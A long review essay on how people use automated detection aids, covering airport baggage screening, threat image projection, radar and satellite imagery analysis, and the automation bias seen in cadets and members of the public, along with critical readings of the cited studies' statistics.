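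Explosives detectors and screeners probably share fewer errors than this, because they rely on different evidence. Software that recognises guns and knives by their shape is likely to share more errors with the person using it. A knife seen edge-on may be hard for both to recognise, and in that case a screener could follow the best possible rule and still catch very few of the software's misses.

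## Rare failures, rare threats and time on task

Discussions of lapses at checkpoints often mix up three conditions: the aid seldom fails, bombs seldom appear, and the screener has been looking at images for a long time. When the aid seldom fails, a screener may stop checking its advice. When bombs seldom appear, a screener may demand stronger evidence before stopping a bag or give up the search sooner, with or without an aid. In a long session, attention may decline regardless of how common bombs are or how good the aid is.

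These conditions are hard to separate at an airport, because when bombs are rare, the aid's misses are even rarer. If one bag in 10,000 contained a bomb (an invented figure) and the aid found 80% of the bombs, it would miss one in every 50,000 bags. Kudrick and Speed (2015), in *Enhancing Human Performance at the Airport Security Checkpoint*, describe a test in which American officers judged an average of 467 bags in two hours. At that pace, a screener would look at images for about 214 hours between bombs that the aid missed. Over the same 50,000 bags, an aid with a 6% false alarm rate would give about 3,000 false alarms, so screeners get constant practice at rejecting false alarms but almost none at finding what the aid has missed.

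### Automation that seldom fails

Psychologists use the word complacency when people watch an automated system less closely than they should and miss its errors as a result. In the classic study, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Each person did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The person was supposed to catch any malfunctions the automation missed. The share that the automation caught stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

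After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation with varying reliability. When monitoring the systems was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, regardless of the automation's reliability.

This experiment mainly compared automation of constant reliability with automation whose reliability changed, although writers often cite it as proof that people miss rare failures. Some people in the constant condition had automation that failed often. Even at the high setting in this line of experiments, the automation caught only 87.5% of malfunctions and missed one in eight, so failures were far more common than one missed bomb in 50,000 bags.

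Other results do suggest that rarity makes failures harder to catch. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews a later summary by Parasuraman and others in which people caught 70% of engine malfunctions when they did the monitoring themselves and less than 40% when automation did it. Pilots, despite their professional experience, caught less than 60%. In another experiment from the same summary, people caught fewer of the automation's failures when it was more reliable.

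*Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) came closer to testing a truly rare failure. According to a later paper, *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015), detection in that study got worse during a 30-minute session, especially among people who had several complex tasks. People with one complex task did best, but their detection also declined somewhat. This qualifies the reassuring result from 1993, because it suggests that having no other task may not fully protect people from missing a rare failure.

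Competing tasks still seem to matter a great deal. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, review eye-tracking studies in which people who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the automated task. Moving that task to the centre of the screen did not help. People apparently focus on the work they have to do by hand, which may be sensible when the automation is nearly always right.

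Older studies of piloting and tracking tasks conflict on whether steering helps people notice failures. Gawron describes an experiment by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots in a landing simulator missed failures only when they were steering the affected axis. In simpler tracking tasks, Kessel and Wickens repeatedly found that people who were steering noticed failures sooner than people who were watching. Steering may help when people can feel a fault through the controls, but hinder them when it takes up the attention they need to notice one.

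### Watching a process and judging a picture

Complacency should be less likely when screening baggage images than when monitoring a simulated engine. A bag stays on the screen until the screener decides about it, but an engine reading can go wrong at any moment, and a person who is looking elsewhere may never see it. The screener also has to decide about every bag, whereas a person monitoring automation may correctly do nothing for half an hour.

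The same difference makes it risky to apply research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, to screening. That research began in 1948, when Mackworth had Royal Air Force radar operators watch a clock-like hand for occasional jumps. The operators missed more jumps after 10 to 15 minutes, and a short break restored their performance. Speed and colleagues point to a 1995 review of 42 such studies in which no signal lasted longer than 1.5 seconds. A moment's distraction is enough to miss a signal that short, but a screener who looks away can look back, and can reverse the belt if the bag has moved on.

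The more recent *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* tested 56 people on a traditional vigilance task. They watched a stream of images, most of which lasted 0.8 seconds, and responded when one lasted 1.2 seconds. Although these targets were not very rare, at 10% to 20% of the images, people quickly became worse at telling them from the others and less willing to respond.

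A screener with an explosives detection system has something like a competing task, because the system doesn't help find guns and knives. A screener who shifted attention to those weapons should find more of them, but fewer of the bombs the system fails to mark. In the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners with the aid found guns and knives about as well as those without it, so there was no sign of such a shift. However, the experiment was much shorter than a screener's career, and the participants knew that the aid missed a quarter of bombs.

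The results on monitoring apply more directly when screeners see only the images that the software has flagged. A supervisor who is meant to notice when such a system starts missing knives is monitoring a process, probably alongside other duties, and has no image that would reveal the failure.

### When threats are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, even if each one is equally easy to see. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered pictures of objects. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

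A change in willingness to say yes could produce this effect without any loss of skill. By the earlier formula for the ideal criterion, a screener with a d′ of 3 who only wants to give as many correct answers as possible should find 93% of targets when half the bags contain one, 58% when 2% do and about 6% when one bag in 10,000 does.

Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007) support this explanation, since rare targets changed people's criterion rather than their sensitivity. With baggage images, ordinary d′ is only approximate, because the curve for targets is wider than the one for harmless bags. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes an alternative measure, called d_a, that allows for this:

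d_a = √[2/(1 + *s*²)] × [z(hit rate) − *s* × z(false alarm rate)]

Here *s* is the ratio of the standard deviation for harmless bags to that for targets, about 0.6. Suppose a screener finds 86% of targets and stops 20% of harmless bags, then becomes stricter and finds 64% while stopping 2%. Ordinary d′ rises from 1.9 to 2.4, which would suggest that rare targets had made the screener better at the job. With *s* at 0.6, d_a is 1.9 both times. Buser varied prevalence in a laboratory test of professional screeners, found the usual prevalence effect and concluded that d_a was a valid measure for this task.

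New professionals show the effect too. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 new TSA officers on simulated bags. The officers first judged three blocks of images without feedback, in which at most 5% of the images contained a threat. They then judged a block with feedback in which half did, followed by another block with few threats. They found a larger share of the threats when threats were common. They also did better in the last block than in the first three and were more willing to stop a bag, so the effect of seeing many threats seems to have lasted at least for a while. The officers had just finished training, so the result does not establish how experienced screeners would respond.

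People may also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, cite several studies that found this. Being more willing to report knives will not help a screener who stops searching before looking at the knife.

An aid sorts bags into two groups with different prevalence of bombs. In the earlier example, 1 in 750 marked bags contains a bomb, compared with 1 in 47,000 unmarked ones. A screener who responds to prevalence will therefore need stronger evidence before reporting a bomb in an unmarked bag, which an observer could mistake for over-reliance on the aid.

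### Twenty minutes, thirty minutes or an hour

European rules limit continuous screening of X-ray images to 20 minutes, after which the screener takes a break or moves to another post. American officers had a 30-minute limit in 2015. Speed and colleagues could not establish where it came from, though people usually cited vigilance research. An airport security expert told Buser that the European limit probably came from the same research.

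As airports move screeners to remote rooms away from the checkpoint, the 20-minute limit makes them lose more time walking back and forth. Buser and colleagues therefore tested longer sessions. In a laboratory, professional screeners judged images for an hour, some with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and others without breaks. Both groups maintained their detection performance, and the breaks made no difference to it. How readily screeners stopped bags changed over the hour, and the longer session may have caused more distress.

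Buser and colleagues then followed screeners at a European airport for four months. The screeners worked in a remote room for up to 60 minutes at a time. The share of threats they found fell over a session only when they judged many images per minute. They also worked faster and stopped fewer bags as the session went on. Airports count this as efficiency, but stopping fewer bags could also mean that screeners needed stronger evidence before stopping one. Buser thinks time on task changes screeners' willingness to stop a bag rather than their sensitivity, and she suggests airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

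The field study is the most realistic evidence on this question, but working screeners are harder to compare than volunteers. They differed widely in how well they performed, how long they worked and how long they preferred to work. If those who tire easily stopped early, the people still screening after 50 minutes would be unusually resilient, and their average performance would understate the decline. Screeners who stayed longer did not report more distress, but that could also be because those who minded least stayed longest.

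*Data collection for the Transportation Security Administration* reports a larger test that Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, ran for the TSA. The team tested 187 officers at six checkpoints over six months. Officers judged bags for two hours without a break on equipment made to look and work like their own, while cameras tracked their eyes.

The design was unusually good for studying aids. Of the 1,000 bags prepared for each officer, 99 contained bombs or bomb parts, and the team also imaged the same 99 bags with the threats removed. The team copied any boxes the machine's software had put on a bag with a threat to the same places on the harmless version. An officer who only followed the boxes would treat both versions alike, so any difference in the verdicts must come from the officer's own reading of the image.

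Kudrick and Speed's presentation describes 87,438 judgements but gives no results. An average officer would have seen about 46 threats in two hours, or roughly four every ten minutes, which is too few to trace one person's decline. All the officers together, however, saw several hundred threats in each ten-minute period. Officers screened between 85 and 1,000 bags, so the slowest spent more than ten times as long on each bag as the fastest. Officers who control their own pace can slow down when they tire, but people watching Mackworth's clock could not.

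Earlier studies of search and inspection disagree on whether performance falls over time. Speed and colleagues cite studies of TSA screeners in which sensitivity fell, rose or stayed the same. They also mention aerial inspectors whose detection of noxious weeds declined over several hours, and aircraft inspectors who showed no decline during a self-paced four-hour test. A fixed limit of 20 or 30 minutes is a reasonable precaution, but the research on screening doesn't establish that performance drops at either point.

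### A night without sleep

A night without sleep may affect a screener differently from an hour of screening. Smith and colleagues studied sleep loss in military personnel who search sonar scans of the ocean floor for threats. The 36 people whose results they analysed were formally trained in the task and stayed awake for about 24 hours. Each did four searches of up to three hours, at 7:00, 18:00, around 00:30 and 7:00 the next morning.

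Each scan contained ten targets, and five were the type that mattered most in that session. In three of the four sessions, an aid put a dashed circle around each object that might be of that type, and the person accepted or rejected each circle. The other session, one of the two daytime sessions, had no aid. The researchers kept the aid's hit and false alarm rates secret for security reasons but made them similar to those of real systems.

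| | Daytime, no aid | Daytime, aid | 00:30, aid | 7:00 next day, aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 79% | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Correct circles rejected | – | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Wrong circles accepted | – | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Minutes taken | 89 | 103 | 84 | 73 |
| How well confidence tracked accuracy | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

On the last measure, a score of 0.5 would mean that people were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. By the final morning, most participants said they were very sleepy, yet they still found as many targets and used the aid about as well as before. Their confidence predicted their accuracy slightly less well, mainly because they were more confident about their false alarms. This matters because naval commanders use these confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object. Participants also trusted the aid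 less as the night went on.

Smith and colleagues expected the aid to protect people against tiredness, but the experiment can't show that it did. Nobody worked without the aid at night, so people might have done equally well unaided. During the day, the aid made no difference to the number of targets found. Practice could also explain the night results, since the night sessions always came last and people finished them faster.

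The test was also not very sensitive to small losses, because each person had only five main targets per session. The paper's overall measure of sensitivity, which stayed at about 0.6 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, is even harder to interpret. People get credit for rejecting a wrong circle or correctly naming another type of target, but not for ignoring rocks and debris, so their false alarm rates of 73–82% look far worse than they would in baggage screening. The sleepiness ratings do help to separate time awake from time on task, because people almost always gave the same rating before and after a session.

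### Bombs that exist only on the screen

Because real threats are rare, airports also show screeners fake ones. Threat image projection, or TIP, merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a passenger's bag. Buser puts the share of bags with a projected threat at about 1–4%. If the share were 2% and one bag in 10,000 held a real threat, a screener would see 200 projected threats for each real one.

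TIP gives screeners feedback that the job otherwise lacks. A colleague's search shows whether a stopped bag was harmless, but screeners don't normally learn what was in the bags they cleared. When TIP projects a threat, the system records whether the screener detected it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many European airports send screeners with low scores for extra training and make them pass a test before they return to work.

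At the airport in the study, screeners found 88% of projected threats. A hypothetical screener with a d′ of 3 who aims only to be right as often as possible would find 58% at a prevalence of 2%. Real screeners may do better partly because they consider a missed threat much worse than a needless search. They may also be more skilled than this hypothetical screener, or projected threats may be easier to spot than real ones.

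To investigate this last possibility, Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from the airport's own machines. The sample deliberately included extra missed threats. After correcting for this, they found that 24% of images had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle. Unrealistic scenarios were also common, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. About a third of the images had at least one of these problems. The problems were much more common when the system projected the threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%).

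Screeners who learn to look for such flaws could score well without getting better at finding real weapons. The images came from older single-view machines, so newer systems may have different flaws. And a screener who sees that a gun appears to pass through a shoe may well have recognised the gun before noticing the flaw.

TIP scores can still be useful if each screener sees enough projected threats. Buser examined whether the scores predicted screeners' performance in covert tests with real objects, and concluded that they can be a valid measure of detection at work. About 100 projected threats per screener gave acceptable reliability. At a prevalence of 2%, a screener would have to view 5,000 bags to see that many, which would take about 21 hours at the pace of the officers in the Sandia test. Even then, a score of 88% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so managers should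 not rely on small differences between screeners.

### Whether the aid marks a projected bomb

A projected bomb tests how a screener uses the aid only if the aid responds to it. An explosives detection system analyses measurements of real material, but a projected bomb is only image data. If the machine adds the bomb after its detection software has run, the software cannot detect it. The system could then leave the bomb unmarked or add a frame that the software did not generate.

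The choice would greatly affect what screeners learn about the aid. Suppose airports project images of bombs onto the X-rays of 100 of every 10,000 bags, and the aid has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 6%. Real bombs are so rare that they hardly affect these figures.

| Projected bombs with a frame | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are true | Unmarked bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
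| None | 0 | 600 | 0% | 100 |
| 80%, like real bombs | 80 | 594 | 12% | 20 |
| All | 100 | 594 | 14% | 0 |

If projected bombs never have a frame, screeners get a lot of practice at finding bombs the aid has missed. But nearly every alarm they see will be false, and they will learn from TIP that a red frame means nothing. Six of the 600 false alarms will also be miscues, because they will occur in bags with a projected bomb. The earlier estimate that 4–8% of alarms would be true with inserted threats would not apply.

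If every projected bomb has a frame, screeners will learn to treat bags without one as safe. They will get no practice with the aid's misses, and a high TIP score will show only that they stop marked bombs. Marking projected bombs as often as the aid marks real ones avoids both problems, though the frames should also go on the kinds of bomb that the software can detect.

Airports could check how their machines respond by recording alarms separately for projected threats and for the real objects that covert testers carry. The testers' bags go through the scanner, so the aid responds to them as it would to an attacker's. If the aid frames the testers' bombs but not the projected ones, a screener who depends heavily on it could pass the covert tests and fail the projected threats. There would be no such gap for a screener who ignores the aid and searches well, at least when the bombs are equally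 easy to see.

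## Analysts of satellite and radar imagery

An imagery analyst who reports a missile launcher may never learn whether it was one, whereas checkpoint staff can open a suspicious bag and find out what is in it within minutes. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) notes the lack of evidence that even one Iraqi mobile Scud launcher was destroyed in the Gulf War, although the terrain was fairly open and barren.

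Without this kind of feedback, analysts can hardly learn from experience how often an aid's marks are correct, so someone who can check the marks has to tell them. Researchers also have trouble checking, so they mostly use images in which they planted the targets themselves or knew where the vehicles were parked.

### What an analyst has to go on

A satellite scene can contain far more objects than a bag. In a hypothetical example, an aid that wrongly marked 2% of the 300 vehicles in a scene would make six false marks in one image. Researchers also can't count the harmless places in a landscape as they can count harmless bags, so they often report false alarms per image or per unit of area, which is not enough to calculate an ordinary d′.

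Analysts also know things that are not in the image. *Human-On-The-Loop*, a discussion by Arthur, Ayers and colleagues, mainly staff of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, describes how analysts look at the same area repeatedly and learn what normally happens there. They combine this with other intelligence and with their knowledge of geography, history and engineering. An analyst who knows that a farmyard held no trucks last week has a reason to look more closely at a faint shape there today.

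This background knowledge should make it easier to catch the errors of an aid that analyses one image at a time. However, the experiments on radar images mostly tested people on single images of places they had never seen, so the results may underestimate what an experienced analyst can contribute.

Arthur and colleagues worry that analysts who look at fewer images will become less sensitive to subtle signs of activity, but they argue this without measuring it. Goh's baggage experiment suggests otherwise, since practice with a reliable aid improved later unaided searches. However, its participants still looked at every image, and an analyst who sees only what the software has selected would not get the same practice.

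Analysts can often consult colleagues before they report. But according to See and colleagues, a mobile launcher can drive away within three to five minutes of firing, which leaves little time for a second opinion.

### Expert analysts and aids of known reliability

In the most relevant experiment, Setter, Marciano and colleagues tested 12 expert radar image analysts from the Israeli Air Force (*The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, 2007). The researchers took radar images of vehicles and other objects from a public database and placed them in background scenes, following common military doctrine for positioning forces. Each scene contained 10 to 18 objects, a mix of targets and distractors. The analysts clicked on every object they thought was a target.

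In half the blocks, a simulated aid put red rectangles around some objects. The researchers told the analysts beforehand whether 80%, 50% or 33% of the marked objects would be real targets. Each aided block of 12 scenes had a matching block without the aid, made from mirror images of the same scenes, so the researchers could separate the effect of the aid from the difficulty of the scenes.

| Marks that were correct | Targets found, with aid | Targets found, no aid | Distractors reported, with aid | Distractors reported, no aid | d′ with aid | d′, no aid |
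|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 58% | 27% | 18% | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 23% | 24% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| 33% | 52% | 66% | 21% | 26% | 0.87 | 1.06 |

With the most reliable aid, analysts found 13 more of every 100 targets but also wrongly reported 10 more of every 100 distractors. With the least reliable aid, they found 13 or 14 fewer targets and reported 5 fewer distractors. The aid that was right half the time made almost no difference. The changes in hit rate differed significantly between all three aids, while the changes in false alarms differed only between the most and least reliable aids, and only with borderline significance.

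Setter and colleagues conclude that the aid's reliability changed how willing analysts were to report a target, but not how well they could tell targets from distractors. The d′ values in the table above, calculated from the average rates, mostly agree with this. The paper's own d′ values are averages of separate scores and are higher. Its d′ differences have the opposite sign to its other differences, so either the signs or the column labels are reversed. Either way, none of the differences exceeds about 0.25, and they did not vary reliably with the aid's reliability. With only 12 analysts, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

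The result is still disappointing for the 80% aid. Analysts who used it well should have had more hits without many more false alarms, but these analysts seem to have become more willing overall to report a target. If half the objects were targets, the share of their reports that were correct would have fallen slightly, from 76% to 72%, and a planner reading them would have received more real targets along with a few more false ones.

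The paper does not give separate figures for marked and unmarked objects, so it is unclear which of the two the extra false alarms were on, or whether analysts overlooked targets that the aid had left unmarked. The paper calls overlooking such targets "attentional tunnelling" and lists it among the errors to expect.

The paper also doesn't report what share of the objects were targets, and the usefulness of the marks depends on that share. Reliability in this experiment is what earlier sections called positive predictive value. If half the objects were targets, a mark that is right half the time carries no information, and a mark that is right a third of the time is evidence that the object is *not* a target. If only a fifth were targets, even the worst aid would have been useful. The 50% aid's lack of effect would make sense if about half the objects were targets, but that is a guess.

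### When the aid states its confidence

Setter and colleagues suggest that an aid should give a level of confidence for each object instead of a single reliability for the whole block. Analysts could then be lenient with the objects most likely to be targets and strict with the others. Spain (2009) tested a version of this idea in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*. The study recruited 115 psychology students and analysed the results of 106, after removing nine who gave the same answer on every trial.

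The students looked at simulated radar images for one second each and decided whether an enemy soldier or vehicle was present. Enemies faced left and friendly forces faced right. Half the images had moderate visual noise and half had severe noise. After each image, most students saw a message from an aid that a target could be present, with 25%, 50% or 75% confidence. These figures were accurate, so a target was present in 75% of the images given 75% confidence. The students learned after each trial whether they had been right.

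| Stated confidence | Images with a target | Images on which students reported a target | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 36% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 54% | 48% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 63% |

Students followed the aid's stated confidence closely and made more false alarms when it was higher. But Spain found that sensitivity (d′) was no higher with the aid (0.29) than without it (0.31), so the confidence figures seem to have been useless.

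That comparison probably understates the benefit. The dissertation reports d′ separately for each level of confidence, and the figure for the aid seems to be an average of these. But within each level, the aid gave the same message for every image, so it could not help the students tell images with targets from those without. It helped by separating the 75% images from the 25% ones. Pooling the three levels in the table gives a hit rate of about 65% and a false alarm rate of about 45%, for a d′ of roughly 0.5, so the students did gain something from the aid.

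They could have gained more from the aid. By this estimate, they were right on about 60% of the aided images. They would have been right on nearly 69% if they had always reported a target when the aid's confidence was 75%, never reported one when it was 25%, and judged the image themselves when it was 50%. A confidence of 25% was as informative as one of 75%, because it meant a 75% chance of no target, but many said afterwards that they had ignored the aid at 25% and 50% because they thought it was wrong.

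Spain defines ideal compliance as reporting a target on 75% of images when the aid is 75% confident. Students who viewed the noisier images with an aid described as highly advanced reported a target on 82%, which is too much compliance by that standard. But the standard is probability matching. Since d′ for these images was close to zero, the students could barely tell whether a target was present, and they would have been right more often if they had reported one every time the aid was 75% confident.

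The aid's reputation also affected the students' answers. Half of the students with an aid read that it came from the nation's top military research firm and was in use in the Middle East. The others read that it came from a small technical college and fell short of the usual standard. The two aids performed identically, but students with the prestigious one reported targets in more images (58% compared with 52%) and gave more false alarms (51% compared with 45%). They continued to trust it more, even though they saw the correct answer after each trial. An analyst who seldom gets feedback would have even less chance to correct a false impression.

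The students were beginners, and a one-second glance is very different from an analyst's normal search, so the experiment is better evidence about how people interpret stated probabilities than about how analysts read radar images.

### Looking for a Scud launcher

The idea of having software search radar images on analysts' behalf is much older than these experiments. The US Air Force pursued it urgently after the Gulf War, and See and colleagues tested an early version of such software on real images. An F-15 had recorded the images over a base in Florida in 1995. They showed a real Scud launcher parked near a truck of similar shape and a smaller communications van, in an open field, beside a line of trees, or among scattered pines and bushes.

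Twelve volunteers from an Air Force base looked for the launcher in the same 180 images with and without an aid. None had used radar in operations, but nine had taken part in earlier experiments with such images. The launcher was always present, so they only had to say where it was. The aid put boxes around the four places in each image that its algorithm ranked highest. In a third of the images, all four boxes were on background clutter. In another third, two were on the launcher and the truck, and in the rest, three were on the three vehicles.

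Overall, the aid made no difference, since people located the launcher in 79% of images with or without it. They were more confident with the aid, however, rating their certainty at 4.4 out of 6 instead of 4.1. The average conceals large differences between images:

| | Open field | Tree line | Scattered pines | All sites | Seconds taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 5.5 |
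| All boxes on clutter | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% | 8.3 |
| Launcher and truck boxed | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% | 5.0 |
| All three vehicles boxed | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% | 4.2 |

See and colleagues conclude that an aid whose marks are all wrong is worse than no aid. That is plausible, given how misplaced marks affect screeners looking for knives, but the comparison is weak. The unaided figures cover all 180 images, while those for misplaced boxes cover only the 60 on which the algorithm had failed. An algorithm may well fail on images with faint vehicles, which people would also find harder. In the open field, people did best when every box was wrong and worst when every vehicle had a box, which shows how much the sets of images could differ. The researchers had also shown people those 60 images without boxes and could have compared the two results, but they report only the overall unaided average.

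People did not follow the boxes blindly. Against a plain background, they found the launcher every time despite four wrong boxes. Misplaced boxes slowed them most among the pines, where they took 14.5 seconds on average, compared with 8.6 without the aid.

The third correct box helped even though the launcher had a box in both cases. The researchers suggest that people saw the aid as more reliable when it marked vehicles instead of clutter. A simpler explanation is that the volunteers knew to look for three bright spots close together. Three clustered boxes showed them where the whole group was, and they then had only to pick out the longest vehicle. If so, the aid helped by revealing context, much as a familiar pattern of activity helps an analyst.

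The mismatch between confidence and accuracy was clearest among the pines. When the aid put boxes on the launcher and truck, people rated their confidence at 4.3 and were right 53% of the time. Without the aid, they rated it at 3.1 and were right 63% of the time. The images differed between the two conditions, so the aid may not have lowered accuracy, but confidence was a poor guide to it. This matters when someone passes a location to a pilot who will not see the image.

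### How many false marks are too many

See and colleagues also review earlier experiments and infer that aids help when they find at least 70% of targets and produce no more than four false alarms per image. The evidence for the false-alarm limit is mixed. In a 1986 simulation by Jauer and colleagues, people correctly designated 67% of targets both unaided and with an aid that gave three false alarms per image. The share rose to 90% with one false alarm and 93% with none. In Fulkerson's 1980 experiment, which also used radar images, the aid always marked the target. People did clearly better than unaided only when the aid gave one false alarm, but they did not do reliably better with one than with four. Participants said that too few false alarms made them uneasy.

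The acceptable number of false marks per image depends on the scene and on how quickly an analyst can dismiss each mark. Four false marks in a small patch of desert are a much greater nuisance than four in a view of a whole port.

Aids did better in experiments on naming ships in infrared images. Weisgerber and Savage (1990) gave people an aid that suggested which of seven classes a ship belonged to, and people named more ships correctly even when the suggestion was right only half the time. A follow-up by Kibbe and Weisgerber found a reliable benefit only when the aid was 70% or 90% accurate, and the best aid saved just 0.3 seconds. The tasks differed as well as the sensors, so these results don't show that aids suit infrared images better than radar. With seven classes, a suggestion that is right half the time is far better than a one-in-seven guess, whereas a yes-or-no aid with the same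 accuracy may be worthless. The threshold of about 75% accuracy from the earlier section therefore should not be applied to aids that name objects.

Extra advice can make things worse when the aid is poor. Entin and colleagues (1996) tested aids that found 90% of targets in simulated scenes but also marked either 10% or 40% of the other objects. People could ask for more detail about each marked object. A list of the three closest matches helped most with the more accurate aid and least with the less accurate one. Presumably, a false alarm is easier to believe when the software lists three targets it might be.

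The Air Force also tried target recognition in flight. *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration* (Riegler, Stewart and colleagues, 1998) reports the opinions of four operators on a radar surveillance aircraft who had used the software. It marked missile launchers and described their condition, such as whether the missile was upright. All four operators found it useful and thought it improved their awareness of the situation. Three also wanted it to show a confidence level. The study did not measure how many launchers the operators found or how many false marks they accepted. In the experiment on the Scud launcher, people felt surer with an aid that had not made them more accurate, so favourable ratings like these are weak evidence that an aid works.

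### Searching images for nuclear inspectors

Nuclear safeguards, the international checks that countries use nuclear energy peacefully, also involve looking through large numbers of images. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2021) report in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* that the International Atomic Energy Agency is interested in using machine learning to review surveillance recordings and monitor public sources. Their team at Sandia National Laboratories studied how the errors of such models affect the people who use them. In a related report, the team found that some types of error affected people more than others.

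In part of this work, people did a much simpler task, looking for T shapes among L shapes while boxes imitated a model's output. The more accurate the model was, the fewer of its errors people overcame. Perfect use of the aid would produce the same pattern. By the earlier formula, someone with a d′ of 1.5 should accept about 32% of the false alarms from an aid that is 60% accurate and about 89% of those from an aid that is 95% accurate, if half the images contain a target and misses and false alarms are equally bad.

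Inspectors should check unmarked images more carefully than that, because missing signs of a secret weapons programme would be much worse than spending an afternoon examining a harmless building. Experiments with letters on a screen can show how people weigh a model's advice, but not whether inspectors who know a site would notice that the model had missed a new building.

### Cadets who could change their answers

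Militaries worry that officers will accept whatever software recommends. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public sample took the survey in 2022, and the cadets took the same survey in May 2025. To make the groups more alike, the researchers used only members of the public who had attended university and were no older than 25.

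Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft in 7 or 10 seconds each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still undergoing testing.

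Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias, which they defined as changing an answer to follow wrong advice from the AI. They included only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Members of the public followed wrong advice in this way in 9.0% of all rounds with AI advice, and cadets in 3.9%. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimates were 18.2% and 8.3%, after adjusting for differences between the groups such as age and practice scores.

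Even these figures probably understate how often people gave up a correct answer. The paper describes selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but its counts are close to the number expected for all easier rounds with AI advice. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 1,560 such rounds for the public and 524 for the cadets. The paper counts 1,592 and 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Including those rounds lowers the measured rate of switching, because participants who had already chosen the wrong answer could not switch to it.

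Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. If their first answers in the later rounds were about as accurate, the public would have abandoned roughly a third of their correct answers when the AI disagreed, and the cadets about a tenth. That gap is wider than the published one. The cadets' greater skill at the task could still explain part of it, although practice scores did not predict automation bias in the researchers' analysis.

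The same problem affects the paper's other main result, which is that both groups showed "algorithm aversion" by rejecting correct advice in about 45% of rounds. Correct advice came in only about half of the rounds, so this would mean that people rejected around 90% of it. Most of these "rejections" may be cases where people were already right and kept their answer. The figures therefore do not show that cadets and the public were equally reluctant to accept good advice.

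It is also unclear from these results whether cadets were better at judging when to trust the AI. The advice was right only half the time, which is no better than guessing between two options, so anyone who rarely changed an answer would do well. Cadets changed their answers less often than the public in every condition. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not, whereas the public switched about equally often in both cases. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible in general, but in this survey the well-tested advisers were wrong just as often as the others. An experiment with an aid that was right 90% of the time would show whether cadets can also accept good advice when they need it.

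The survey resembles only a small part of imagery analysis. Participants saw one aircraft at a time and never had to find it in a larger scene. They chose between two answers and knew which three features to check. They had no earlier images and no colleague to ask for more information. They answered before seeing the advice, which may protect people from being led by it, whereas marks on a radar image usually appear with the image. The survey could not measure missed targets, because participants could not reconsider their answers in rounds without advice. Few of its cadets will become imagery analysts. The survey supports the narrower claim that these cadets were less likely than similar civilians to drop a correct answer when software contradicted them.

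### Systems in service

The best-known system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to find and identify targets with computer vision and other data. The figures Kahn and colleagues cite concern its speed and staffing. An American army corps reportedly used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days.

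None of these figures shows how many of the objects that Maven marks are real targets, how many targets it misses or how often people overrule it. The staffing figures would look the same whether a small team works quickly because the software gives it a short list of good candidates to examine carefully, or because nobody examines the candidates carefully.

Sources disagree about how much review takes place elsewhere. Early reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases of suspected combatants, suggested that operators had only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, and attribute the way the military used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. Even a reliable figure for review time would not show how many errors the reviewers caught, since the airport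 screeners who missed knives beside a misplaced frame had plenty of time.

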